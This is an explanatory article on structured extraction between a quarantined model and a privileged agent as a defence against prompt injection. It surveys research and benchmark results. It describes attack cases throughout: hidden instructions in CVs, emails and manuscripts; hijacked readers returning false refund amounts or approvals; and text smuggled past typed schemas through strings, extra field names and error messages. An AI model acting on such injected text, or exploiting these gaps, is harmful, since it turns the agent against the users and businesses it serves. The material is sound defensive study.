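# Structured extraction between a quarantined model and a privileged agent: which attacks it blocks and what influence still passes

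## The quarantined model, the privileged agent and the fields between them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that send email, search files, change a database or move money. Much of the text an agent processes comes from strangers, any of whom can write something meant to take it over. One way to limit the damage is structured extraction, which splits the agent in two. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text and fills in a set of fields. A privileged agent, which plans and calls the tools, receives only those fields and never the text itself. The designer sets the fields' names and permitted values beforehand in a schema. For example, a privileged agent that handles invoices might receive a supplier, a date and a total instead of the invoice.

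### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in untrusted data that a model follows as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call it indirect when the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something the system will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

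The same trick can do more in an agent with tools, because the model's output triggers actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The application sends the model the conversation so far, and the model either replies or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends it all back. When the tool fetches the latest emails, the result contains whatever the senders wrote, so the model's next request may be one that a sender asked for. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant.

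Mixing commands with data is an old mistake that engineers have fixed before. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts how the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A new standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel, which blocked the attack. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

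Language models have no such second channel. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a fetched web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and David C points out that the model uses all of them only to predict the next token. Developers tag each part to show whether it came from the user or a tool, but the tags are tokens too, and training only makes the model more likely to follow them.

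Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a passage's style can override its tags. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell which tag enclosed a passage. The training passages were identical under every tag, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. In an ordinary conversation, the probes gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words. That conversation was a case study on one open model, though the researchers found the same pattern in others. The confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes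 showed the least confusion and 70% of the time where they showed the most.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. But this resistance only lowers the rate at which attacks succeed, and an attacker can try again. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. On a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as an untrusted component and puts enforcement in the software around it. The paper's claim that persistent attackers will always get past model-based separation is, by its own account, a conjecture, but designers have reason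 to want a defence that holds when the model fails even if the conjecture is false.

### The dual-LLM pattern

The best-known design of this kind comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, a blog post that the programmer Simon Willison published in April 2023 about AI assistants with access to private data. The design consists of two language models and an ordinary program called the Controller. The privileged agent takes requests from the user and may call tools. The quarantined model reads anything an attacker might have written, has no tools, and has in Willison's words "the potential to go rogue at any moment". The Controller sits between the two models, where it runs the tools, stores the results and controls what each model receives.

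Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The Controller passes the request to the privileged agent.
2. The privileged agent asks the Controller to fetch the email and store it under the name `$VAR1`.
3. The Controller does so. The privileged agent gets the name and nothing else.
4. The privileged agent asks for the quarantined model to summarise `$VAR1`.
5. The Controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and tells the privileged agent that the summary is ready.
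6. The privileged agent asks the Controller to display `$VAR2`, and the Controller puts the actual words on the user's screen.

`$VAR1` and `$VAR2` are sealed values, which the privileged agent can pass on by name but cannot read. An instruction hidden in the email may well hijack the quarantined model, and the summary will then contain whatever the attacker wants. But the quarantined model has no tools, and its output never enters the context of the privileged agent, which does have them. Sealed values can also be tool arguments. In an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), the quarantined model finds an email address in untrusted text, the privileged agent calls the email tool with the variable as recipient, and conventional software fills in the address when the agent makes the call.

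Willison called the result "pretty bad". The assistant becomes harder to build and worse to use, and one bug that leaks untrusted text to the privileged side wastes the effort. Willison allowed an exception to the sealing when the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The Controller can then check that the output is one of those categories and pass it unsealed to the privileged side. Structured extraction extends that exception from one category to a list of fields.

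### When the next action depends on the content

The reason for widening it is that many tasks are impossible with sealed values alone. Costa and colleagues make this exact. Let $D$ be the possible states of the user's data, and let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences (tool calls and a final reply) that solve the task when the data are in state $d$. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

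$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

A task is data-dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the data contains, and data-independent otherwise. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the agent can read them into a variable and send the variable, whatever is inside. Reading the three emails and creating a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting is data-dependent, because the agent must call the calendar only when there is a request. An agent that sees only variable names cannot do this second task reliably, however capable its model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes reported bugs in a software project. If the agent can't read the reports, it has to guess what is broken, possibly among thousands of files.

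Costa and colleagues also tested sealing on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against an agent that sealed every untrusted result. With no attack under way, the sealing agent completed fewer tasks, and the gap varied widely with the kind of work. It completed 47.5% of the workspace tasks against 75.0% for the ordinary agent, and 38.1% of the tasks in the chat application Slack against 93.3%. Data-dependence explains only part of that loss, because this version of the agent also had no quarantined model to write summaries for it. By the researchers' count, data-dependent tasks made up 5% of the workspace set, 10% of the travel set, 43.8% of the banking set and 42.9% of the Slack set.

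In the meeting example, the agent needs only a yes or no, so designers let only that answer through. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, similarly limits what reaches an agent that sorts bug reports. A program gives the report to a fresh model with no files and no network access, asks it a single question, and turns the reply into one of three preset words. The acting agent receives only that word. Other designs let through several fields at once, usually numbers, yes/no answers and choices from a fixed list.

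*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) lets untrusted content affect actions in another way. The privileged agent writes its entire plan before any untrusted content arrives, with a branch for each situation it might meet. At run time, a quarantined model answers a yes/no question about the screen, and an ordinary interpreter follows the matching branch. The privileged agent never sees the answer, but the answer still determines what happens next. *Twin Agent* (2026) objects that planning first is poorly suited to long jobs such as software engineering, because the agent has to inspect feedback and revise its strategy repeatedly.

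### Integrity, confidentiality and the two kinds of flow

Confidentiality requires that secret data not reach anyone without permission to have it, and integrity requires that untrusted data not affect actions that call for trusted input. *SPA* (2026) traces these rules to two classic models of computer security, Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity. Costa and colleagues attach labels to data that show how the rules mirror each other. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a document, and text drawn from two documents may go only to people on both lists. An integrity label can list the people who may have written a document, and the label for text drawn from two documents combines both lists. An injected email that makes an agent send out a password violates both rules. A refund paid on a false claim violates only integrity, because it reveals no secret.

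Foerster and colleagues argue that the dual-LLM pattern guarantees control-flow integrity but not data-flow integrity. Control-flow integrity means that every action the agent takes belongs to a plan made from trusted input. Data-flow integrity means that untrusted data cannot push the agent's arguments or choices outside what the user authorised.

In the original pattern, an attacker can change the data the privileged agent acts on without changing its plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the discovery of this flaw to the Google DeepMind paper on CaMeL, a system that tracks where each value came from. In the example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged agent plans to find the notes, extract the address and the document's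 name, fetch the document and send it. The quarantined model does the extraction, and if something in the notes hijacks it, it returns the attacker's address. The agent then follows its plan as written and sends the document to the attacker.

Control-flow integrity is harder to guarantee once the privileged agent reads a field and plans from it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this for the meeting example. After the agent reads a "yes" drawn from an untrusted email, its next tool call no longer depends only on trusted input, so it breaks the strict rule. They propose a looser rule because a lone yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection. That seems right, but the answer still determines which action the agent takes.

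Untrusted text can also bend a decision without containing any instruction. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of a scientific paper that calls itself the best in its field and so wins a better review from a reviewing agent. They define a property called judgment integrity to exclude this. If $q$ is the user's request, $d$ the untrusted data, $J$ the agent's decision and $\delta$ an addition that would not change the answer of a correct reasoner, then

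$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

where $\oplus$ stands for inserting the addition into the data. In their assessment CaMeL fully secures the attribution of actions to the user and the flow of data between tools, and leaves judgment unprotected. Data-flow integrity in the wider sense given above, which covers choices as well as arguments, takes in many of these cases too.

### A hijacked reader and a lying document

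A field can be wrong because an injection took over the quarantined model and made it return values the attacker chose. It can also be wrong because the document was false, even if the model extracted the value correctly. Research on prompt injection mostly concerns the first case, hijacking. Jacob and colleagues' threat model excludes inputs that merely mislead the model with false content, because they leave its task unchanged. The equation for judgment integrity has a similar limit, because a correct reasoner that had only the document would also change its answer in response to a convincing lie.

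A hijack usually leaves a mismatch between the document and the field, so a person, or a model that the injection does not affect, can expose it by rereading the document. If the document itself contains a false value, every careful reader will extract that value, and only evidence from elsewhere can correct it. Training the quarantined model to resist injections therefore helps only against hijacking. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit. For a filter that screens incoming text, detecting such an attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs.

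Hijacking the quarantined model may give an attacker no more influence than supplying ordinary data would. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a folder for invoices and emails what it finds to the accounting department. A separate quarantined model reads each file and returns yes or no to indicate whether it is an invoice. At worst, an attacker can get a malicious file marked as an invoice, which they could also achieve by planting an actual invoice.

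The argument works for that design because each file has its own reader and each reader returns one bit. It is weaker when one reader handles text by several people. Someone who adds a comment to a long email thread cannot alter what the others wrote, but a comment that hijacks the reader can alter every field extracted from the thread. The argument is also weaker when there are many fields, since an attacker who only lies in the text has to keep the story plausible, while a hijacked reader can return any combination of values the schema permits.

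### A shop's refund agent

In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle emails asking for refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names this as a typical job for agents. The quarantined model reads each email and returns five fields.

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| order | one of the customer's 4 orders |
| reason | one of 4: damaged, not delivered, wrong item, changed mind |
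| amount | whole dollars, 0 to 500 |
| eligible | yes or no |
| summary | free text |

The privileged agent reads the fields together with the shop's instructions but never sees the email. It can pay a refund, refuse one, or pass the case to an employee. Refunds always go to the card on file, so no field can send the money to a stranger's account, and the customer has the most to gain from a false field.

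Suppose a customer's $30 lamp arrived intact. The customer's email might contain hidden text that hijacks the quarantined model, which then returns the lamp's order, "damaged", 500, yes, and a summary describing a ruined purchase. Or the customer might lie that the lamp came in pieces, and the quarantined model, working correctly, would return the same order, "damaged", 30, yes, and an accurate summary of the lie. Both sets of fields fit the schema, and in either case the agent may pay money the shop does not owe while following only the shop's instructions. The question is which of these fields lets an attacker decide what the agent does.

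## What restricting the fields to fixed types blocks

Of the five fields in the refund example, only the summary can hold a sentence. If the designer drops it, none of the email's words reach the privileged agent, so the agent has no injected instruction to follow. Even an attacker who completely controls the quarantined model can then choose only among values that the designer fixed in advance, and the designer can check that none of them is an instruction.

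This argument holds regardless of how clever the attack is or how well the models resist it. Repeated attempts sharply raised the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6, but they do not help the attacker here because every attempt has to fit the same fields. The agent also learns enough about the email to decide what to do next, unlike an agent that sees only sealed values.

### How software enforces a schema

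The argument holds only if the fields contain only what the schema permits. A model prompted for a yes or no can still write a paragraph, especially if it has been hijacked. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends checking the data that tools return for unexpected fields, wrong types and oversized strings, since any of these can carry an instruction. It gives the example of a command in a Boolean (yes/no) field.

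The simplest safeguard is validation. An ordinary program parses the quarantined model's finished output, checks every field against the schema and rejects the output if anything doesn't match. The program contains no language model, so prompt injection doesn't work on it.

Constrained decoding stops the model from producing invalid output in the first place. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Before the next token is chosen, a program works out which tokens could still lead to valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest. If $y$ is the output so far, $p$ the model's own probabilities and $A(y)$ the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of token $t$ is

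$$p'(t \mid y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t \mid y)}{\sum_{u \in A(y)} p(u \mid y)} & \text{if } t \in A(y) \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the refund example, once the model has opened the "reason" field, it can only begin one of the four permitted reasons. Even if an injection has made the model almost certain to write a command, the command's tokens have probability zero. The injection can still affect which of the four reasons the model chooses, because the hijacked model still sets their relative probabilities. The security company Snyk contrasts this method with merely asking a model for JSON (a standard text format for structured data), which it says fails regularly.

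The large providers offer constrained output as standard. OpenAI launched its version in August 2024 with *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, and developers who use OpenAI's *Structured outputs* need not worry about a missing key or an invalid category. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes guaranteed field types and required fields. A schema can also limit the size of a number or the length of a string, but the feature does not support those limits, according to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*. A hijacked reader could therefore return a refund of $50,000, and the shop's own code would have to enforce the $500 limit.

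Schema support also varies among constrained-decoding packages. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) compares six of them on a large collection of schemas, measuring separately how many schemas each package accepts and how reliably the output complies. A package could accept a schema without enforcing all of it, so it makes sense to validate the output even after constrained decoding.

### Three agents rebuilt with typed fields

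Costa and colleagues suggested in a side note that the quarantined model could pass Booleans and enums (choices from a fixed list) to the privileged agent. Jacob and colleagues extended the idea to whole schemas, in a general rule they call type-directed privilege separation. Under this rule, the quarantined model may pass integers, decimal numbers, Booleans, enums, and lists and records built from them. It may pass free text only as a sealed value. To test the rule, Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in an ordinary version and a version with typed fields.

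The shopping agent searches WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, for a product that matches a user's request, and reads reviews before it buys. In the typed version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant the review is. The privileged agent uses the median of each score and the number of reviews. To attack the agent, the researchers added a passage to one review of the right product, warning that the product was illegal and ordering the agent to leave the page. They counted the attack as a success when, in three of five trials, an agent that normally found the right product visited its page but chose something else.

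The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email and can read the user's calendar. Its quarantined model converts the email thread into time slots, each of which must come from a preset list. The meeting description passes to the agent as a sealed value, which the agent copies into the calendar without reading it. A separate model, isolated from the quarantined one, drafts the replies. The attacker took the role of the invitee and demanded the user's calendar for the week, including all event descriptions. The researchers had put a marker phrase into every event description and counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared in any email the agent sent.

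The bug-fixing agent needs a much richer schema. Its quarantined model, unlike the one in Willison's pattern, has tools, so it can explore a copy of the software and run commands there. It returns a bug category from a list of about fifty, one of three sizes for the repair, and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region consists of a file, a first line, a last line and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug". The model gives the file as its number in an alphabetical listing of the project, and ordinary code converts that number to the file's path. A planning model reads these fields and writes three possible repair plans. A judge model, which does see the bug report, returns only the number of the best plan. The privileged agent carries out that plan on a clean copy of the software. The attack was a one-line instruction at the end of the bug report to create an unrelated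 file.

| Agent | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, typed fields | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

After the change, the first two agents did slightly better, with three more successes in 500 shopping requests and one more in 100 email threads, but differences this small could easily be chance. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of natural language in real bug reports. That seems right, because a category and a range of lines show where a fault is but not how the program should behave.

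The bug-fixing figures in the table come from a revised version of the paper, which used GPT-5.2. In the first version, from September 2025, typed fields reduced attack success from 94.3% to 0%, but the share of bugs fixed also fell from 49.7% to 14.6%. The agent therefore lost about seven in ten of its successful fixes in that version, compared with about one in three in the revised version. The researchers expect stronger models to reduce this loss further. They also found the bug-fixing schema hard to design, and settled on it only after considerable testing on a separate set of bugs.

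### What the attacks did not try

Each of the three attacks used one fixed text that demanded one action: leaving the page, sending the calendar, or creating the file. None tried to make the quarantined model return false fields. A demand for a new file cannot pass through a schema of categories and line numbers, so the typed agent was bound to score 0%. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the measurement as a check on a guarantee that the design already provides. The zeros are good evidence that the software kept the injected text out, but very little evidence of how the agent would fare against an attacker who targets the fields.

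Such an attacker's potential gain differs among the three agents and is probably small in the calendar agent. The invited person is the only outsider writing in the thread, and could directly propose any slots that a hijacked reader might return. The attacker also cannot get stolen event descriptions out through a list of time slots.

In the shopping agent, though, the attacker wanted to stop the agent from buying the right product, and false scores could do that. A hijacked reader could give the product no support. Taking the median over the reviews limits the effect of one false score, but the experiment did not test that protection, because the injected text was an order to leave the page and did not mention scores.

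The fields have the most influence in the bug-fixing agent. Whoever controls the quarantined model chooses which file the privileged agent looks at, which lines it suspects and what kind of fault it expects to find. An attacker could point the privileged agent at a working permission check and label the check as faulty. The planner would then write three plans for repairing working code, and the judge, which reads the attacker's report, could be hijacked into picking the most harmful one. A capable privileged agent might notice that the code was fine, or it might weaken the check. The experiment doesn't show how often it would weaken the check.

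Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the privileged agent by filling the fields with irrelevant information. They regard this as arguably distinct from prompt injection and describe the damage as a loss of utility. That fits an agent that wastes time on the wrong file, but a patch that removes a permission check is a security failure. Fixed commands may also represent real attacks poorly, since OpenAI reports a shift towards social engineering, which can work through a plausible but false bug report that contains no command.

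### Typed questions about a web page

With a fixed schema, the designer must foresee everything the agent will need to know. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent decide what to ask as it works. The system hides every part of a web page that the site's owner cannot vouch for, such as reviews, comments and usernames, and shows the agent a labelled placeholder instead. To get information from the hidden content, the agent sends the quarantined model the placeholder's label, a question and the type of answer it wants. The answer may be a Boolean, a date, an integer or decimal number within a range the agent sets, or a choice from a list the agent supplies.

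Letting the agent choose its own questions creates a risk that a fixed schema avoids. The agent could ask for the first letter of a hidden name, then the second, and so rebuild the untrusted text in its own context. The system prompt forbids this, and the software enforces limits of five questions per element in each task and ten options per question. The quarantined model writes a few sentences of reasoning before each answer, and the software discards that reasoning.

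The researchers built ten websites with 100 tasks, half of which required hidden content. Three models completed as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking multiplied the cost by 1.05 to 1.84, although about 15% of the tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less clutter to look at. With masking, the agents still completed most of 41 kinds of task from GitLab, a site for managing software projects. They had to declare four kinds unsolvable because the answer was free text, such as a contributor's name or email address. For these cases, the researchers let the quarantined model return a string if the user approved it first, which makes security depend on the user's attention. The agents then did as well as they had without masking.

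Nikolić and colleagues based their security test on WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections with twelve goals, such as creating an access key or deleting a project. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers strengthened them. They changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the poisoned text, gave the text a more natural title, and had an attacking model rewrite failed attacks using the target's reasoning. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the new attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. All twelve goals are actions outside the user's task, so the 0% result has the same limitation as the zeros that Jacob and colleagues reported.

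But Nikolić and colleagues also looked at false answers. They asked a model to play a perfect attacker, who could replace any of the quarantined model's answers with any other value of the right type, and to work out what harm this could do on GitLab. Most of what it found would only make tasks fail, but two findings were worse.

In the first attack, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it asks the quarantined model whether each one in turn is "dotfiles" and acts on the first "yes". If an attacker's project is higher in the list and its name contains an injection that makes the quarantined model answer "yes", the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. In the second, the user wants to give someone access to a project. The attacker registers a username that begins with the same letters as that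 person's, so it appears in the agent's search, and the rest of the username is an injection that makes the quarantined model confirm it as the right person. The agent then gives the attacker access to the project's code. Both attacks need only a false "yes", but the attacker must guess the user's task in advance, which makes them harder to carry out than an ordinary injection. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering.

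*The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern* (Iskhakov, 2025) describes a similar system in a commercial security product. The main agent asks multiple-choice questions over several rounds, and the quarantined model can reply only with the number of an option. The software keeps names and identifiers outside the agent's context until it writes the final response, and hands the case to a person when the questions fail. In Iskhakov's example, a malicious bug report contains a hidden instruction to publish secret keys, but the agent learns only that the report requests a non-urgent documentation change. A hijacked quarantined model could still have called the report an urgent security issue, and the agent bases its decision on the model's answers, so Iskhakov's conclusion that the hidden instruction is "unable to influence any decisions" is too strong.

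ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes agents that approve or deny employees' requests for access to company systems. The quarantined agents usually convert a request into a category, but sometimes they pass on a summary with anything resembling a command removed. This summary is still free text written by a model that the attacker may control, so the argument from types does not cover it. Neither company reports any attack success rates. According to PromptArmor's *Data exfiltration in OpenAI agent*, OpenAI also recommends structured outputs to users of its Agent Builder, along with human review and recent models.

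### How text gets through a typed interface

A field with a fixed type can still carry any text if that type is a string. Anthropic's example extracts four fields from a sales email: the sender's name, their email address, the plan that interests them, and whether they asked for a demonstration. Constrained decoding guarantees the type of all four, but the first three are strings, so type safety doesn't stop them from carrying injected instructions.

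A designer can require a string to match a pattern, such as that of an email address, a file name or a web address. This gives limited protection, because a matching string can still contain words chosen by an attacker. A typical pattern for email addresses accepts several words joined by dots before the @ sign, and a web address can hold far more. The attack with the similar username relied on the same weakness, since a username can follow all of a site's rules and still contain a message to the model that reads it.

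Jacob and colleagues avoided the problem for file names by passing a position in a list instead of the name. This is safe as long as outsiders cannot write to the list. If an attacker can add a file to the project, the code that turns the number back into a path will pass a file name the attacker chose to the privileged agent. Lists of options have the same weakness when a program copies them from an untrusted page. Numbers can also encode text, especially if there is no limit on how many the quarantined model may return, although the privileged agent would have to decode them before it could follow any instructions they contain.

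Field names can also carry instructions. JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, allows extra fields by default, so a hijacked model could add one whose name is an instruction and whose value is a harmless "true". A validator that checks only the declared fields would let it through. Willison noted in 2024 that OpenAI's structured outputs require developers to forbid undeclared fields, and Google Cloud lists the same requirement for Claude. Anthropic's Java library also rejects classes with a Map field, a type whose keys are not fixed in advance, but developers can turn that check off. Systems that rely on validation alone need to forbid extra fields themselves.

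Text can also escape through errors and refusals. If Anthropic's Java library fails to convert a response into the expected type, its error message includes the response. Anthropic warns developers that this can put sensitive information in their logs. Many agents also feed error messages back to the model so that it can try again, so a hijacked quarantined model could get its text to the privileged agent by causing an error. A model that declines a request on safety grounds may also return an explanation instead of filling in the fields. In both cases the program should send the privileged agent a fixed code and withhold the wording. The masking software's error for a wrong label is safer because it lists the valid labels on the page, which come from the site's owner.

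All of this assumes that the untrusted text went to the quarantined model. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately left one poisoned element unmasked, attack success rose from 0% to 6%. They also had a model mark the untrusted parts of a page using only the page's structure, with all the text removed. Of the kinds of element it should have marked, it missed none on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and just over 10% on GitLab.

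The shop can close these routes in the refund agent fairly easily. It can number the customer's four orders from its own records, check the amount in code, reject undeclared fields, replace error messages with an error code, and either delete the summary or show it only to an employee. The privileged agent would then see no text that a customer wrote, but the false claim about the lamp would still reach it.

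## False values that fit the schema

When the refund agent can't see a customer's text, the customer can influence it only through the values in the extracted fields. The order, reason and amount fields report facts, while the "eligible" field records a judgement, like a product rating or a relevance score. The shop can check facts against its own records, which show that the lamp cost $30. No record shows whether a claim deserved a "yes" or a paper deserved a 7, so the only way to detect a manipulated judgement is to compare it with the one the same quarantined model gives when nobody interferes.

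### How a false amount becomes a payment

In the earlier example of the intact lamp, one email has hidden text that hijacks the quarantined model, and the other falsely says the lamp came in pieces. Suppose the first email's visible text only thanks the shop. The shop has instructed the privileged agent to refund the stated amount when an item is damaged and the claim is eligible.

| Step | Hijacked reader | Honest reader, lying email |
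|---|---|---|
| The quarantined model fills in the fields | lamp's order, damaged, 500, yes | lamp's order, damaged, 30, yes |
| The validator checks them | 500 is a whole number from 0 to 500, so it passes | 30 is a whole number from 0 to 500, so it passes |
| The privileged agent applies the shop's instructions | calls the refund tool with the amount 500 | calls the refund tool with the amount 30 |
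| The payment software runs the call | pays $500 to the card on file | pays $30 to the card on file |

The validator works correctly both times, because it checks only whether the schema allows the amount. The privileged agent is no better placed to catch the error, because the split that keeps the injection from reaching it also hides the evidence that the amount is false. A single agent that read the first email might notice that a thank-you note is an odd way to report a broken lamp, but the privileged agent never sees the note.

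Better resistance to prompt injection would stop only the first payment, because a reader that ignored the hidden text would report that the customer was satisfied. The second email contains no injection, and a better reader will extract its false claim more reliably.

A model that resists injected instructions can still return incorrect fields, even when nobody is lying. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can avoid obeying an instruction in a document either by processing it as data or by silently dropping it. Most benchmarks count both as secure. The paper uses a test with 1,168 instances to tell the two apart, and finds a tradeoff between security and faithful processing across models and defences. Honest customers also write instructions, such as "ignore my last email, it was the lamp that broke, not the vase". A quarantined model that drops this sentence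 could return the wrong order.

### Data injection

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) calls the second kind of attack data injection. The attacker supplies data that contains no explicit instruction to the agent, and the agent does the damage while trying to carry out the user's request. The paper compares this to data-only attacks on ordinary software, in which the attacker runs no code and changes only the program's data.

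They divide data injection into two types. One is an unsafe data flow, in which untrusted data ends up in a tool's arguments or in the final answer. For example, a user asks for an email summarising recent news, and false claims and a phishing link from a fake article end up in the email. Both lamp refunds involve an unsafe data flow, although the first starts with a prompt injection.

In an unsafe control flow, the agent treats untrusted data as instructions because the user's task seems to require it. For example, a user might ask the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the guide it finds installs malware. The guide doesn't have to override anything, since the user asked the agent to follow it. Typed fields block this attack because the guide's commands don't fit in them, but a false yes or no can still determine the agent's next action.

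Kim and colleagues tested prompt injection and data injection on an ordinary agent, with four models from 2024. The table gives the share of AgentDojo user tasks on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Prompt injection | Data injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.0% | 34.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted prompt injection far better than the other models, but data injection succeeded against it three times as often as prompt injection. On a second benchmark of command-line tasks, data injection succeeded on 79% to 89% of tasks, depending on the model.

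The two columns measure different things, however. The second counts an unsafe data flow as a successful attack as soon as the attacker's data reaches a privileged operation, whether or not harm follows, so an agent that emails the news it was asked to email can count as attacked. This column is better read as a measure of exposure than of damage. It still supports the argument about the email containing false information, because a model has no reason to refuse data that the user told it to use.

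Sealing values does not solve this problem, as the example of Bob's document showed. The researchers also tested f-secure, a design in which the planning model sees only references to untrusted data, and found that it stopped prompt injection but not data injection. Their own system reduced the success rate of both attacks to 0%, but they counted an attack as failed whenever the system warned the user. The system gave about 1.5 warnings per AgentDojo task, so in practice the result depends on the user recognising that the value is false.

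### Manipulated ratings

Those experiments recorded whether untrusted data reached an operation, but not how far an attacker could move a number. Research on AI peer review comes closer to measuring that. A model reads a manuscript and returns a rating, which is a typed field extracted from an untrusted document. The author wants a high rating and can hide text in the file.

The average effect can be small. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) added a request for an uncritical review to 1,441 papers, and the average rating rose by about 0.35 points, to 7.21. The position of the request made a big difference, with 62.7% of papers scoring an 8 when it was at a boundary of the document. Repeating the request added little. The written reviews had nearly the same mix of topics among the strengths and weaknesses, so an editor reading only the prose would have had little reason to suspect the rating.

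Other reports give much larger shifts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), a commentary, cites an increase from 5.34 to 7.99. It also describes a test with Google's Gemini in which hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. The instructions given to the reviewing model therefore seem to affect how far an attack can move the rating. A designer may be able to limit attacks through those instructions, but a model told to find fault will presumably be unfair to honest authors too.

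A small shift can also mean that the model already judged nearly every input favorably. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) examined 1,000 reviews of papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, written by a wide range of models. Simple hidden prompts raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without them. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden prompt like those readers had discovered in real preprints that June and found no clear effect on GPT-4o, which already rated the papers very highly. Likewise, a refund reader that marked nearly every claim as eligible would look robust to injection but be useless for screening claims.

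Averages can also hide large changes in individual papers' scores. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI review systems on 50 rejected papers, most of them originally submitted to ICLR 2025. MLR had the smallest average change of these systems, but the changes in its own scores had a standard deviation of 1.85 points. When a separate model scored MLR's reviews, the standard deviation was 2.46. Some of that spread may be ordinary variation between runs, but a system whose average hardly changes can still add two points to the one paper an author cares about.

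Another system in that test, AgentReview, changed its own scores very little, probably because it scores almost everything between 4 and 6. A third, AI Reviewer, uses a meta-reviewer that never receives the injected text, much as a privileged agent never sees the email. The separate model's scores for AI Reviewer's reviews also changed little. The researchers suggest two possible reasons, the meta-reviewer's isolation and the limitations section in the review template, but the comparison doesn't separate them.

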